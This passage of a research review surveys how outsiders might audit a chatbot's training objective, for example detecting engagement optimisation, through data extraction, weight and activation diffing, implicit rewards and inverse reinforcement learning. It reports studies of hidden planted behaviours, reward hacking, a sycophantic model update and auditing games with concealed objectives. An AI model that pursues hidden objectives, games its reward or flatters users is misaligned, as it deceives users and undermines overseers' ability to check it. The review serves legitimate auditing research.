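Barbero and colleagues repeated the extraction on Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained from a Qwen2.5 base model by reinforcement learning on a public set of questions. Given the opening of its template, the model wrote a question, some reasoning and an answer. Some of the generated questions matched training questions word for word, including one on dividing polynomials. Reinforcement learning had also raised the probability of many training questions, in some cases from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$.

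The researchers found this surprising because the training rewarded answers and never asked the model to produce the questions. Supervised fine-tuning raises a similar puzzle, since normally only the reply counts towards the loss. They offer a tentative explanation. If one training step on question $Q$ and answer $A$ changes the weights $\theta$ to $\theta'$, then approximately

$$\log P(Q;\theta') \approx \log P(Q;\theta) + \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log P(A \mid Q;\theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log P(Q;\theta)$$

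where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The two gradients are the directions in which the weights would have to move to make the answer and the question more probable. When these directions partly agree, the product is positive, and a model that learns the answer also becomes more likely to write the question.

Later work found much less of a trace. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, mixed 64 problems from a mathematics benchmark into the 640 prompts of a reinforcement learning run and held back another 64. They tried to tell the two groups apart by the probability the model assigned to the written solutions. This test scored 0.66 after one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the problems and 0.91 after two, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After a matching amount of reinforcement learning, it scored 0.49, the same as before training.

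The reinforcement learning changed the model's accuracy, which rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the problems it had trained on and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the others, although with so few problems the gap was only just distinguishable from chance. The written solutions became less probable by the same amount in both groups. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which checked only the final answer and so never pushed the model towards any particular written solution.

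The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Barbero and colleagues measured the probability of the questions, while Dai and colleagues measured the probability of the solutions, and the second training run was very short. Other methods may also work better than measuring probabilities. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) looks for prompts on which a model's reasoning has settled into a similar structure each time. Its tests used 300 examples from each model's reinforcement learning data and 300 problems from outside it.

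Even an inspector who recovered every training prompt would not know whether the developer had scored the model's replies for clarity or for how likely the user was to ask a follow-up question. The reward is fairly easy to guess for a mathematics problem, but not for open-ended chat.

Extraction would be more useful if the developer had filtered the fine-tuning examples to keep long conversations. Many long, companionable chats among the generated texts would be a good reason to ask where they came from. The questions the model writes on the user's behalf are probably a better clue than its replies, because the replies come from the finished model. If it tends to end on a question, its replies will show that whichever stage of training produced the habit.

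### Models whose data is unpublished

Barbero and colleagues also tried their prompt on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. It produced a user's complaint about an error in some Python code and a worked attempt at a problem with nested square roots. Both are plausible post-training examples, but Alibaba has not published the data, so the researchers could not score them.

OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, present the same difficulty. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss*, describes a mostly English dataset focused on science, coding and general knowledge, and post-training similar to that used for o4-mini. To find out more, Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open-weight models short neutral openings such as "Actually," without a chat template, and collected 256,000 continuations. The gpt-oss models wrote about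 programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Llama models leaned towards literature, and Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou suspect reflects heavy training on such questions.

How often a model brings up a subject is an unreliable measure of its training. The gpt-oss models wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, but Kwon and Zou point out that they are not necessarily worse than the others on legal benchmarks. When the researchers restored the chat template, models often answered a neutral opening with a short question, such as what the user would like to think through. Kwon and Zou attribute this to ordinary post-training for working out what a user wants. An inspector who counted questions to check whether a developer had rewarded a model for keeping people talking would have to account for this habit.

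*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the sizes of numbers in gpt-oss's weights to infer what text the model was trained on. Each token in a model's vocabulary has its own row of numbers in the weights. In gpt-oss, about 936 rows are unusually small, probably because the tokens never appeared in training and a standard procedure gradually shrank their rows. Some of the unusually large rows belonged to Chinese phrases from adult websites. When the author asked gpt-oss and GPT-5 to translate such phrases, the models translated some but not others, which suggests that they had seen some of the phrases in training. A commenter objected that many factors affect the size of a row and that the argument about shrinking depends on training details that outsiders would have to confirm. Even if the method correctly identifies strings a model has seen,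 it doesn't reveal the training objective, because a developer can use the same strings under any objective.

### Searching for data that would produce the same change

With the base model as well as the finished one, outsiders can calculate exactly how post-training changed each weight. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, searched public web text for documents that would have moved the weights in the same direction. The finished model first labels the candidate texts. For each text $x$, the researchers then calculate the change that training on it would make, and choose a set $\mathcal{B}$ whose combined effect points from the base weights $\theta_0$ towards the final ones $\theta_f$:

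$$\max_{\mathcal{B}} \;\sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}} g(x) \cdot (\theta_f - \theta_0)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the direction one training step on $x$ would move the weights. The full method repeats the comparison at points between the two models and picks texts one at a time to avoid choosing near-duplicates.

In one test, a small model had been trained on the hidden data to sort news articles into four categories. A new model trained on 1,000 texts chosen by this method reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen texts and 88% for the real data. The method also worked fairly well for a Llama model fine-tuned on web documents. However, the texts chosen for that model were barely closer to the real ones than random texts were, scoring 1.329 compared with 1.331 on a measure where lower is closer. Data chosen by this method can therefore have a similar effect on a model without being similar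 to the original data.

Morris and colleagues assume that the outsider knows the training method, and their tests involve a single round of fine-tuning on examples, whereas commercial post-training has several stages. If one of those stages had rewarded session length, the method would still return a set of documents, because it searches only for documents.

### What activity on unrelated text reveals

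At each layer, a language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts these numbers even when the model processes text about something else.

They ran 10,000 ordinary documents through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference in the middle layer:

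$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average of } \left( h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}} \right)$$

They then interpreted the result in two ways. One technique converts $\bar{\delta}_j$ into the words it most resembles. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". The other, called steering, adds a scaled-up copy of $\bar{\delta}_j$ to the activations while the model writes. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered financial model started recommending high-growth stocks.

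To measure how informative this was, the researchers gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had been trained on. A grader that knew the answer scored the agent from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad subject or purpose.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could try on both models | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
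|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat access only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent that could only chat did far worse, even with ten times as many prompts. The method worked about as well as before in a more realistic test on a smaller group of models. In that test, the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, so the difference also included all of the developer's own post-training.

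This may be less useful for checking commercial models, because Minder and colleagues found minimal traces or none from ordinary chat training. They think the strong signal is a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning example is about cake, the model can reduce its loss by shifting its activations slightly towards cake on every input. When they removed this shift, most of the models they tested got worse on the fine-tuning data and better on ordinary text. When they mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data in equal parts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject.

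Whether this method could detect an engagement objective depends on how the developer trained for it. If the developer ended post-training with a separate round that used only conversations that had kept users talking, activation differences might well reveal the objective. If the same conversations were mixed into a million examples of coding, mathematics and safety training, the method would probably find nothing. Developers normally mix training data, so this could happen without any intent to hide the objective.

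### Reading the weight changes directly

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied broader post-training in OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They subtracted the base weights from the post-trained weights and used a standard decomposition to find the directions in which each layer had changed most. To interpret a direction, they ran a million user conversations through the model, took the ten that aligned most strongly with that direction and the ten at the opposite extreme, and had GPT-5.1 summarise them.

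In Qwen, 26 directions concerned emoji and six concerned politics, mostly Chinese political essays. OLMo and Llama had one or two emoji directions and no political ones. The emoji result also predicted behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emoji half the time, OLMo 26% of the time and Llama 6%. All three models had directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which seems to have been unexpected.

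Because OLMo's training data is public, it can be used to check what the method missed. In a sample of 3,000 examples, political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the post-training data, depending on the dataset, yet no direction corresponded to it. Mathematics made up between 4.8% and 7.7% but accounted for only 1.5% of directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the presence of data may not be enough to change a model's behaviour, and they point to OLMo's poor mathematics scores. That may be right, but an inspector also has to allow for the possibility that the method missed an effect. In either case, finding no direction related to prolonging conversations would be weak evidence that the developer had not trained the model on data of that kind.

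Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in words, so no separate interpretation step is needed. The descriptions were accurate in two proof-of-concept settings, one involving hidden behaviours and the other newly learned facts. The researchers trained the add-on on artificial fine-tunes whose content they already knew, so its descriptions of a full commercial post-training run would need to be checked separately.

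### When there is no base model

All of these comparisons need an earlier version of the model, which many releases don't include. OpenAI published gpt-oss without its base model. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base*, the researcher Jack Morris modified the smaller model within two weeks so that it behaved like a base model again. The modified version may be useful for studying what the model knows, but it is a poor substitute for the original base model because Morris started from the post-trained weights. Subtracting it from the released model would mostly measure Morris's changes.

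Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, instead build a reference model for comparison. They fine-tune a different public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on around 10,000 ordinary user prompts. The reference learns to imitate the suspect in everyday use but isn't trained on any unusual prompts that switch on a special behaviour, so the two models should differ on those. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts by the size of the difference and examined the highest-scoring groups.

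They trained one test model to adopt a romantic tone when a user disclosed acute emotional distress, which is close to the kind of behaviour that worries people about chatbots. Ordinary instructions made up 90% of its training data. On new messages disclosing such distress, the difference was 7.7 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts, compared with only 0.9 on similar messages that should not set off the behaviour. So this method can find a behaviour that makes up a small part of the training data, provided the behaviour is confined to particular situations and the inspector's prompts come near them.

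The results on commercial models were weaker. Haselhorst and colleagues tested two Chinese models on politically sensitive questions about China. Qwen2.5 stood out clearly, at 5.0 standard deviations, but DeepSeek-7B reached only 0.9. Base and chat versions of Llama 2 showed no such difference, which suggests that the effect is specific to how the Chinese developers post-trained their models. The researchers say their comparison cannot establish whether anyone installed the behaviour deliberately. They also note that any two separately post-trained models will differ somewhat on sensitive prompts because they handle refusals differently.

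The method depends on the special behaviour being rare. If a chatbot tried to prolong every conversation, it would do so on the 10,000 ordinary prompts as well, the reference would learn to copy it, and the difference would disappear. Activation matching might therefore catch a chatbot that becomes clingy when a lonely user says goodnight, and miss one that ends every reply with a hook. (Scanning for hidden triggers is a related use of the same tools.)

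### Comparing whole chat models

Researchers can also compare two companies' finished models directly. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) did this with a crosscoder, a tool related to the sparse autoencoder that Goodfire applied to Olmo's preference data. A crosscoder breaks down the activity of two models into a single list of features. Ordinary crosscoders tend to find features that the models share, so the researchers reserved part of the list for features that only one model could use.

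Researchers compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. They tested these features by steering, which means turning a feature up or down and observing how the model's answers change. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it wrote something close to propaganda when the Party-alignment feature was turned up and gave a more truthful answer when it was turned down. The same intervention had almost no effect on Llama. When the researchers compared gpt-oss-20b with a DeepSeek model, they found a feature in gpt-oss-20b that controls refusals over copyright, which they had not known to look for. Turning it up made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

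The researchers found these value-laden differences between models that companies had already released, without access to any training data. However, most features that the method assigned to only one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The American exceptionalism feature appeared in four of five runs of the analysis. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether the features came from deliberate training or from accidents of the data.

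Detecting training for engagement would depend heavily on which models are compared. A feature for keeping the user talking might stand out if only one of the two developers had trained for it, but it would probably be classed as shared and overlooked if both had. An inspector would ideally compare successive versions of one product, and Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that such a comparison could have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release. Only OpenAI had the weights needed for that comparison, and in the researchers' preliminary experiments the method had trouble comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions.

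## Inferring a reward function from a model's outputs

If training reached the best solution of the penalised objective, an outsider can work out the difference in reward between two replies by comparing the probabilities that the trained model and its reference model give them. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward that would explain observed behaviour. It is a more direct way to study the training objective than searching the weights for traces of data, but it soon runs into the problem of identifiability.

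### The implicit reward

Write $p$ for the trained model's probabilities in that best solution, and $Z(x)$ for the factor that rescales them to add up to one. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out this derivation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses it as the basis for the training method of the same name. The first term on the right is the implicit reward. Calculating $Z(x)$ is infeasible because it requires adding up a term for every possible reply, but $Z(x)$ is the same for all replies to one prompt, so it cancels when an outsider compares two of them.

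Imagine that a user asks for ideas for a weekend trip. One possible reply lists three places and ends. The other lists the same places and then asks what sort of trip the user enjoys. The reference model gives each reply half the time, and the trained model gives the plain reply 20% of the time and the one with the question 80%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference in reward is

$$0.1 \times \left( \log\frac{0.8}{0.5} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.5} \right) = 0.1 \times (0.47 + 0.92) \approx 0.14$$

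The inferred reward difference depends heavily on $\beta$, which outsiders often don't know. Under the standard assumption about annotators, a difference of 0.14 means that they chose the reply with the question about 53% of the time, a very weak preference. If $\beta$ had been 1, the same probabilities would imply a difference of 1.39, meaning that annotators chose that reply 80% of the time.

With both sets of weights, an outsider can calculate the ratio for any reply by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each model. With a closed model, the outsider usually has only samples. Long replies almost never recur word for word, so the outsider has to sort them into kinds, such as those that do or don't end with a question, and count each kind. In the weekend example, a hundred samples from each model would put a margin of about 0.06 on either side of the 0.14. A kind of reply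 that turned up once in 100,000 conversations would probably not appear in the samples. The outsider would also need samples from the reference model, which a chatbot's users normally can't get.

The formula also returns a reward for models trained without one. A developer could have fine-tuned the reference model on examples, 80% of which ended with a question, and reached the same probabilities without scoring any replies. The implicit reward restates how the model changed. An outsider can treat it as a record of what the developer rewarded only with separate evidence, such as a technical report, that the developer used the penalised objective and trained until the model was close to the objective's best solution.

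### Three rewards that fit one number

Even if the outsider knows that $\beta$ was 0.1 and that training went perfectly, the 0.14 has several possible explanations:

- The developer wanted longer chats, and the reward paid 0.28 whenever the user wrote back. Users wrote back to the question 90% of the time and to the plain reply 40% of the time, so the question earned 0.14 more on average.
- The developer wanted the model to find out what users need, and the reward paid 0.14 for a question whose answer would change the advice.
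- The developer had no view about questions, but annotators found them friendly and chose them 53% of the time.

Only the first is direct optimisation for engagement. The annotators' taste might be a proxy for engagement, if friendly questions keep people talking. The implicit reward for this prompt is the same in all three cases.

Successive stages of training make matters worse. If a second stage uses the model from the first as its reference, then the log-ratio between the final model $p_2$ and the original $p_0$ is a sum:

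$$\log \frac{p_2(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} = \frac{r_1(x,y)}{\beta_1} + \frac{r_2(x,y)}{\beta_2} + K(x)$$

where $K(x)$ again depends only on the prompt. In the weekend example, training moved the odds of a question from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1. A developer could have done this in a single stage. Another could have rewarded engagement until the odds were 8 to 1, noticed that users found the model clingy, and added a stage that halved them. Both would release the same model, and nobody could recover the 8 from the final ratio. A checkpoint from between the stages would settle it, but ordinary open-weight releases don't include one.

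Often the only earlier version in a release is the base model. The ratio then also includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward. Some training recipes drop the penalty, in which case the optimal model gives only the highest-scoring replies, however small their lead. How close a real model comes to that optimum depends on how long and how hard the developer trained it, so the size of the ratio no longer has a fixed relation to the size of the reward.

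### What the theory of inverse reinforcement learning adds

This ambiguity was known long before chatbots. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all rewards for which an observed behaviour would be optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because all behaviour is then equally good (Martin, *Lecture6 IRL*, university lecture slides). Choosing a more sensible reward from the set takes an extra rule, such as preferring one under which the agent's best action beats its second-best by as much as possible.

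Ng and Russell assumed that the agent behaves optimally, and two of their three methods also need its full policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. Open weights supply the policy. But a chatbot that samples its replies is not optimal in their sense, because it will sometimes give a lower-scoring reply. The penalised objective avoids this problem because a model that optimises it still gives lower-scoring replies with some probability. It also rules out a reward of zero for every reply, because training on that reward would have left the reference model unchanged.

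Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains even with unlimited data. Their results cover agents that usually choose the better action but sometimes choose a worse one, with probabilities that depend exponentially on value. The penalised objective produces agents of this type if the reference model's log-probabilities are counted as part of the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that such an agent's behaviour determines the reward up to two kinds of change.

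One is potential shaping, which moves reward from one moment to another:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation before an action $a$, $s'$ is the situation after it, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $\Phi$ can be any function of the situation that is zero at the end. In a conversation, a developer could reward the model early for asking a good question, then subtract that reward, adjusted for the discount, at the next turn. The model would behave the same. An outsider studying a model trained on whole conversations therefore can't tell at which turn it was rewarded.

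The other change, which Skalse and colleagues call $S'$-redistribution, matters more for engagement. A reward can depend on what happens after the action, but behaviour reveals only the average reward over the possible outcomes. In the weekend example, a reward of 0.28 whenever the user writes back averages 0.252 for the question and 0.112 for the plain reply. A developer who assigned those two scores to the replies themselves, without looking at what users did, would produce the same model. Even unlimited samples from the model would not reveal which reward the developer had used.

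The engagement reward and the fixed scores would favour different behaviour if users behaved differently. If the developer trained again on people who never write back, the engagement reward would give no credit for a question, while the fixed scores would favour it as before. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of the next events differ from those in the original setting, any values in the new setting are implied by some reward that fits the original behaviour. The proof requires rewards that can depend on what happens next, as a reward for keeping users talking does. An outsider who inferred a reward from a model trained on office workers would therefore have no guarantee about what the developer's actual reward would encourage with lonely teenagers.

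These theorems assume a finite number of situations and actions, unlimited data, and an agent that chooses exactly as the observer supposes. A language model meets the first assumption because it has a finite vocabulary and a length limit. Open weights meet the second because they give exact probabilities, which are as good as unlimited samples. Commercially trained models meet the third only roughly, because their training stops before the optimum and combines several stages.

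The same framework helps explain why preference data would be so valuable to an outsider. If annotators make more mistakes when two replies are close in quality, their choices indicate which reply is better and by how much. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of this kind, covering every fragment of behaviour, would determine the reward for everything that can happen. Real annotators' mistakes don't follow a formula, and real datasets are finite. But even in the ideal case, a finished model reveals less about the reward than the comparisons used to train it.

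Observing an agent in more than one environment can also reduce the ambiguity. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate superficial differences in how a reward is written, such as its scale, from differences that the right experiment could reveal. If the observer can watch the agent in any environment, their algorithm needs a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents with an entropy term, which plays a role similar to the penalty. They show that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching behaviour under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments.

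These results hold only for an agent that works out again how to earn its reward each time the environment changes. A deployed chatbot's weights are fixed, so a new prompt only elicits behavior it has already learned in training. The equivalent experiment would be to retrain the model with the same reward on different users, which only the developer can do.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

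The discussion so far has assumed that the observer knows how a reward turns into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward and a planner, where the planner turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases and mistakes. Any reward can then fit any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner.

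Scientists often deal with this problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and prove that several absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. In one, the agent has no preferences, and its planner always produces the observed behaviour. In another, the agent greedily pursues a reward of 1 for whatever it does. In a third, it tries to minimise a reward that is negative for everything it does. Reversing both the reward and the planner in any sensible pair also gives another pair of about the same simplicity. A chatbot that asks questions 80% of the time could be good at prolonging chats, extremely bad at ending them, or following a habit with no aim.

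The proof assumes that the observer knows the agent's behaviour perfectly and that the programming language can express steps such as reversing a sign in a few symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue for the conjecture that the explanations people would call reasonable are more complex than the absurd ones. They say an observer needs assumptions about preferences and rationality to choose a reasonable explanation, and that no amount of observation can supply those assumptions.

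I think this result is less damaging for training objectives than for human preferences, its original subject.

The planner in this case is the training algorithm, and developers often publish its outline. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more probable, so a reward that punished questions would not normally have raised their share from 50% to 80%. This rules out the reversed reward, but leaves open how thoroughly the developer trained the model and whether the model exploited some error in the reward. Knowing the training algorithm does not help to infer what goal the model itself pursues, because nobody knows the planner in that case.

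The importance of this ambiguity depends on the purpose of the inference. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a false reward is good enough for imitating an agent if it produces the right behaviour, but not for learning the agent's motives. A regulator checking a company's promise needs the true reward, or at least the relevant facts about it, but much of the experimental evidence on language models comes from tests of imitation.

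### Experiments on models with known rewards

Researchers test these methods by training a model on a known reward and then trying to recover it. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this with two small Pythia models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then paired non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from its earlier version, and fitted a reward that scored the non-toxic text higher, giving double weight to pairs it ranked wrongly. On 500 test sentences, the inferred reward distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

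Those figures are slightly better than the original classifier's. A perfect copy of the classifier would only have matched it, so the accuracy measures agreement with the sentences' labels and is weaker evidence that the method recovered the reward. Fitting the smaller model's reward also produced 60 versions, one after each pass through the data. Eight of them performed similarly well, though some mainly punished toxic text and others mainly rewarded clean text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because each version may reflect a different human preference. But it is a problem for someone trying to establish which reward a developer used, since the developer used only one.

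An outsider could run the method on any release that includes an earlier version of the model, but would have to decide in advance what to look for. Joselowitz and colleagues sorted text by toxicity before inferring a reward function. Someone who instead sorted replies by whether they ended with a question would recover a reward for ending with one, but would not learn why the developer's reward had favoured such replies.

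Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to measure the ambiguity. Their method assigns a probability to each of a range of possible rewards and updates those probabilities as it receives more pairs of replies. They tested it on seven models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, again using a toxicity classifier as the known reward. The inferred reward scored the trained model's reply higher than its baseline's 75% of the time for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. When they repeated the test with a reward for helpfulness, the figure was about 73% for both.

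The range of plausible rewards narrowed steadily over five rounds of evidence. When Bou and colleagues trained a new model with the reward inferred in the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training with rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training with the original classifier had.

However, the range includes only weighted sums of fixed features of the reply, and it would normally narrow as data accumulated even if the true reward lay outside it. The inferred reward also doesn't depend on the prompt or on what the user does next. It could represent a reward for asking questions, but not a reward for asking only when a request is vague, or one given when the user writes back. An inspector using it to study engagement might therefore become increasingly confident in the wrong explanation. The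 inspector could run the method on a release that included a baseline model, but would have no known reward to check the result against.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, come closest to what an outsider could do, because they need only samples from the trained model and its baseline. For each prompt, they mix one reply from the trained model with four from the baseline, and train a separate network to pick out the trained model's reply. The network gives each reply $y_i$ a score $R$, and its estimated probability that $y_i$ is the right one is

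$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

To do this well, the network has to learn the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. It therefore learns the implicit reward without calculating $Z(x)$.

Beigi and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The inferred rewards ranked replies in much the same order as the real ones, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89, and agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. The researchers also trained new models on the inferred rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new models' replies to the originals' in 46% to 49% of comparisons, so the two were nearly indistinguishable. This is good evidence that the method can recover the implicit reward of a 7-billion-parameter model. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can lead to the same model, but say they need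 only one that faithfully explains the change.

They then use a sparse autoencoder to break the inferred reward into features and look for those behind reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its reward. In a model with length bias, they found 22 such features, including some for restating points, adding unnecessary caveats and padding lists. This step requires roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour. An inspector interested in engagement would need to collect a few hundred replies that prolonged a chat for no good reason, then check which features were unusually active in them. That might show how a model prolongs conversations, but it would be much weaker evidence of whether the developer had rewarded it for doing so.

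The baseline in these experiments was the model immediately before reinforcement learning. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, show the risk of working without a baseline. They gave models short scenarios, such as one about a baker's friend who privately rates a cake one star out of five, and asked which of eight phrases the friend would use. From the answers, they estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative, to being kind, and to how the speaker comes across.

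The method works on closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the estimated weights moved in the expected direction when the prompt asked for honesty or kindness. But when Murthy and colleagues post-trained two open models, using two preference datasets and two training methods, the choice of starting model seemed to affect the weights more than the dataset or training method did. So an outsider who found that a closed chatbot put a heavy weight on pleasing people could not safely conclude that its developer had rewarded this in post-training.

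### Putting a reward into words

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method that describes a reward as a short list of objectives in plain language. The method collects replies to the same prompts from successive checkpoints. A language model examines how the replies changed and proposes objectives, such as being more specific, and other models score the replies on each one. The method selects the objective that best explains the reward not yet accounted for. Before adding it to the list, the method checks that judges score it consistently and that the scores follow a regular trend during training. It then repeats the process on the remaining reward.

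In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, Obj-Disco captured more than 90% of reward behaviour, both for rewards the researchers had constructed and for publicly available reward models. Chen and colleagues calculated this figure by training a new model on the discovered objectives, measuring its average score under the original reward, and dividing that by the original model's score. They didn't subtract the model's score before training, so the figure doesn't mean that the objectives explain 90% of what training changed. In a separate test, people saw a reply from the original model and picked the most similar of four alternatives. They chose the new model's reply 36% of the time and the untrained model's 21% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

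Chen and colleagues also examined a public reward model designed for general helpfulness. In 59% of 34 runs, Obj-Disco reported an undesirable objective, such as being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts. The intermediate checkpoints seem to have been important. The method found the problem in three out of four trials when it had the full sequence of checkpoints, but in one out of four when it had just the first and last.

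Chen and colleagues also tried other methods on this reward model, which produced different explanations of the same reward. In a representative trial, Obj-Disco explained the reward mainly by clear, specific advice and longer replies. A simpler method, which proposed objectives from a single random sample, put most of the weight on factual accuracy and informative detail. Another, restricted to a list of 15 ready-made objectives, gave its largest weight to "engagement and conversational persistence". An inspector using the ready-made list might have accused the developer of optimising for engagement, while one using the simpler method might have cleared the developer.

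An outsider with an ordinary open-weight release can't run Obj-Disco, because it needs the reward signal as well as the checkpoints. A developer, or an inspector with access to the developer's files, could run it before release. An outsider might try substituting the implicit reward for the real one, but the resulting list would describe only how the model had changed and would keep all the ambiguity of the ratio.

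### What further prompts could expose

The three explanations of the weekend example agree about the original request but make different predictions about other situations, provided that training included enough prompts of each kind:

| Situation | Reward for longer chats | Reward for clarifying needs | Annotators' taste for questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes a vague request | Ask a question | Ask a question | Ask a question |
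| The user says "thanks, that's all" | Ask a question | Say a short goodbye | Ask a question |
| The model can hold back its best suggestion as a teaser | Hold it back | Give it | No preference |
| The user is boarding a flight and can't reply | No preference | Give the best answer available | Ask a question |

A model that asked questions after goodbyes and also held back its best suggestions would be hard to explain by a taste for questions alone. The developer's defenders could say that annotators must have liked teasers too. Each addition of this sort makes the rival explanation more elaborate, and brings it closer to a reward for engagement under another name. (Audits of models with planted objectives test how well people find revealing behaviour when they don't know what they are looking for.)

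The last row of the table is the least reliable. If hardly any users in training were boarding a flight, the reward had little influence on how the model responds to them. A developer who rewarded longer chats might have given the model a general habit of asking questions, even in situations where asking isn't rewarded. An unusual prompt can therefore reveal a habit without showing which reward produced it. Rafailov and colleagues listed generalisation beyond the training data as an open question for their own method.

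Some differences would remain hidden however many prompts the outsider tried. The strength of the developer's preference stays unknown unless $\beta$ is public. The outsider also can't tell from the final model how much each training stage contributed. And any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt has no effect on the probabilities. For example, a developer could add a bonus to every reply based on how long users typically spend on the topic, and the bonus would cancel out. This would break a promise to keep usage data out of the reward, but it wouldn't make the model more engaging.

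Prompting a chatbot also can't reveal where the reward scores used in its training came from. One developer might train a reward model on session logs, and another on the preferences of annotators who happened to favor the same replies by the same margins. The two reward models would be the same function and would train identical chatbots, although only the first developer used engagement data.

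## Audits of models with objectives planted on purpose

Choosing prompts to separate the three explanations of the weekend example was easy because the explanations were already listed. An inspector of an unfamiliar chatbot has no such list. To measure how well people do without one, researchers run blind audits, also called auditing games. One team trains a model towards a hidden objective, and another team, which doesn't know the objective, tries to identify it. Since the first team knows the right answer, it can calculate how often the auditors' methods succeed, which nobody can do for a commercial model whose training is secret.

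### A model trained to please reward models

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues, introduced an influential auditing game. The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, even where the reward models were wrong. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe how Marks's team planted this objective, and repeat the work on Llama 3.3 70B with some changes.

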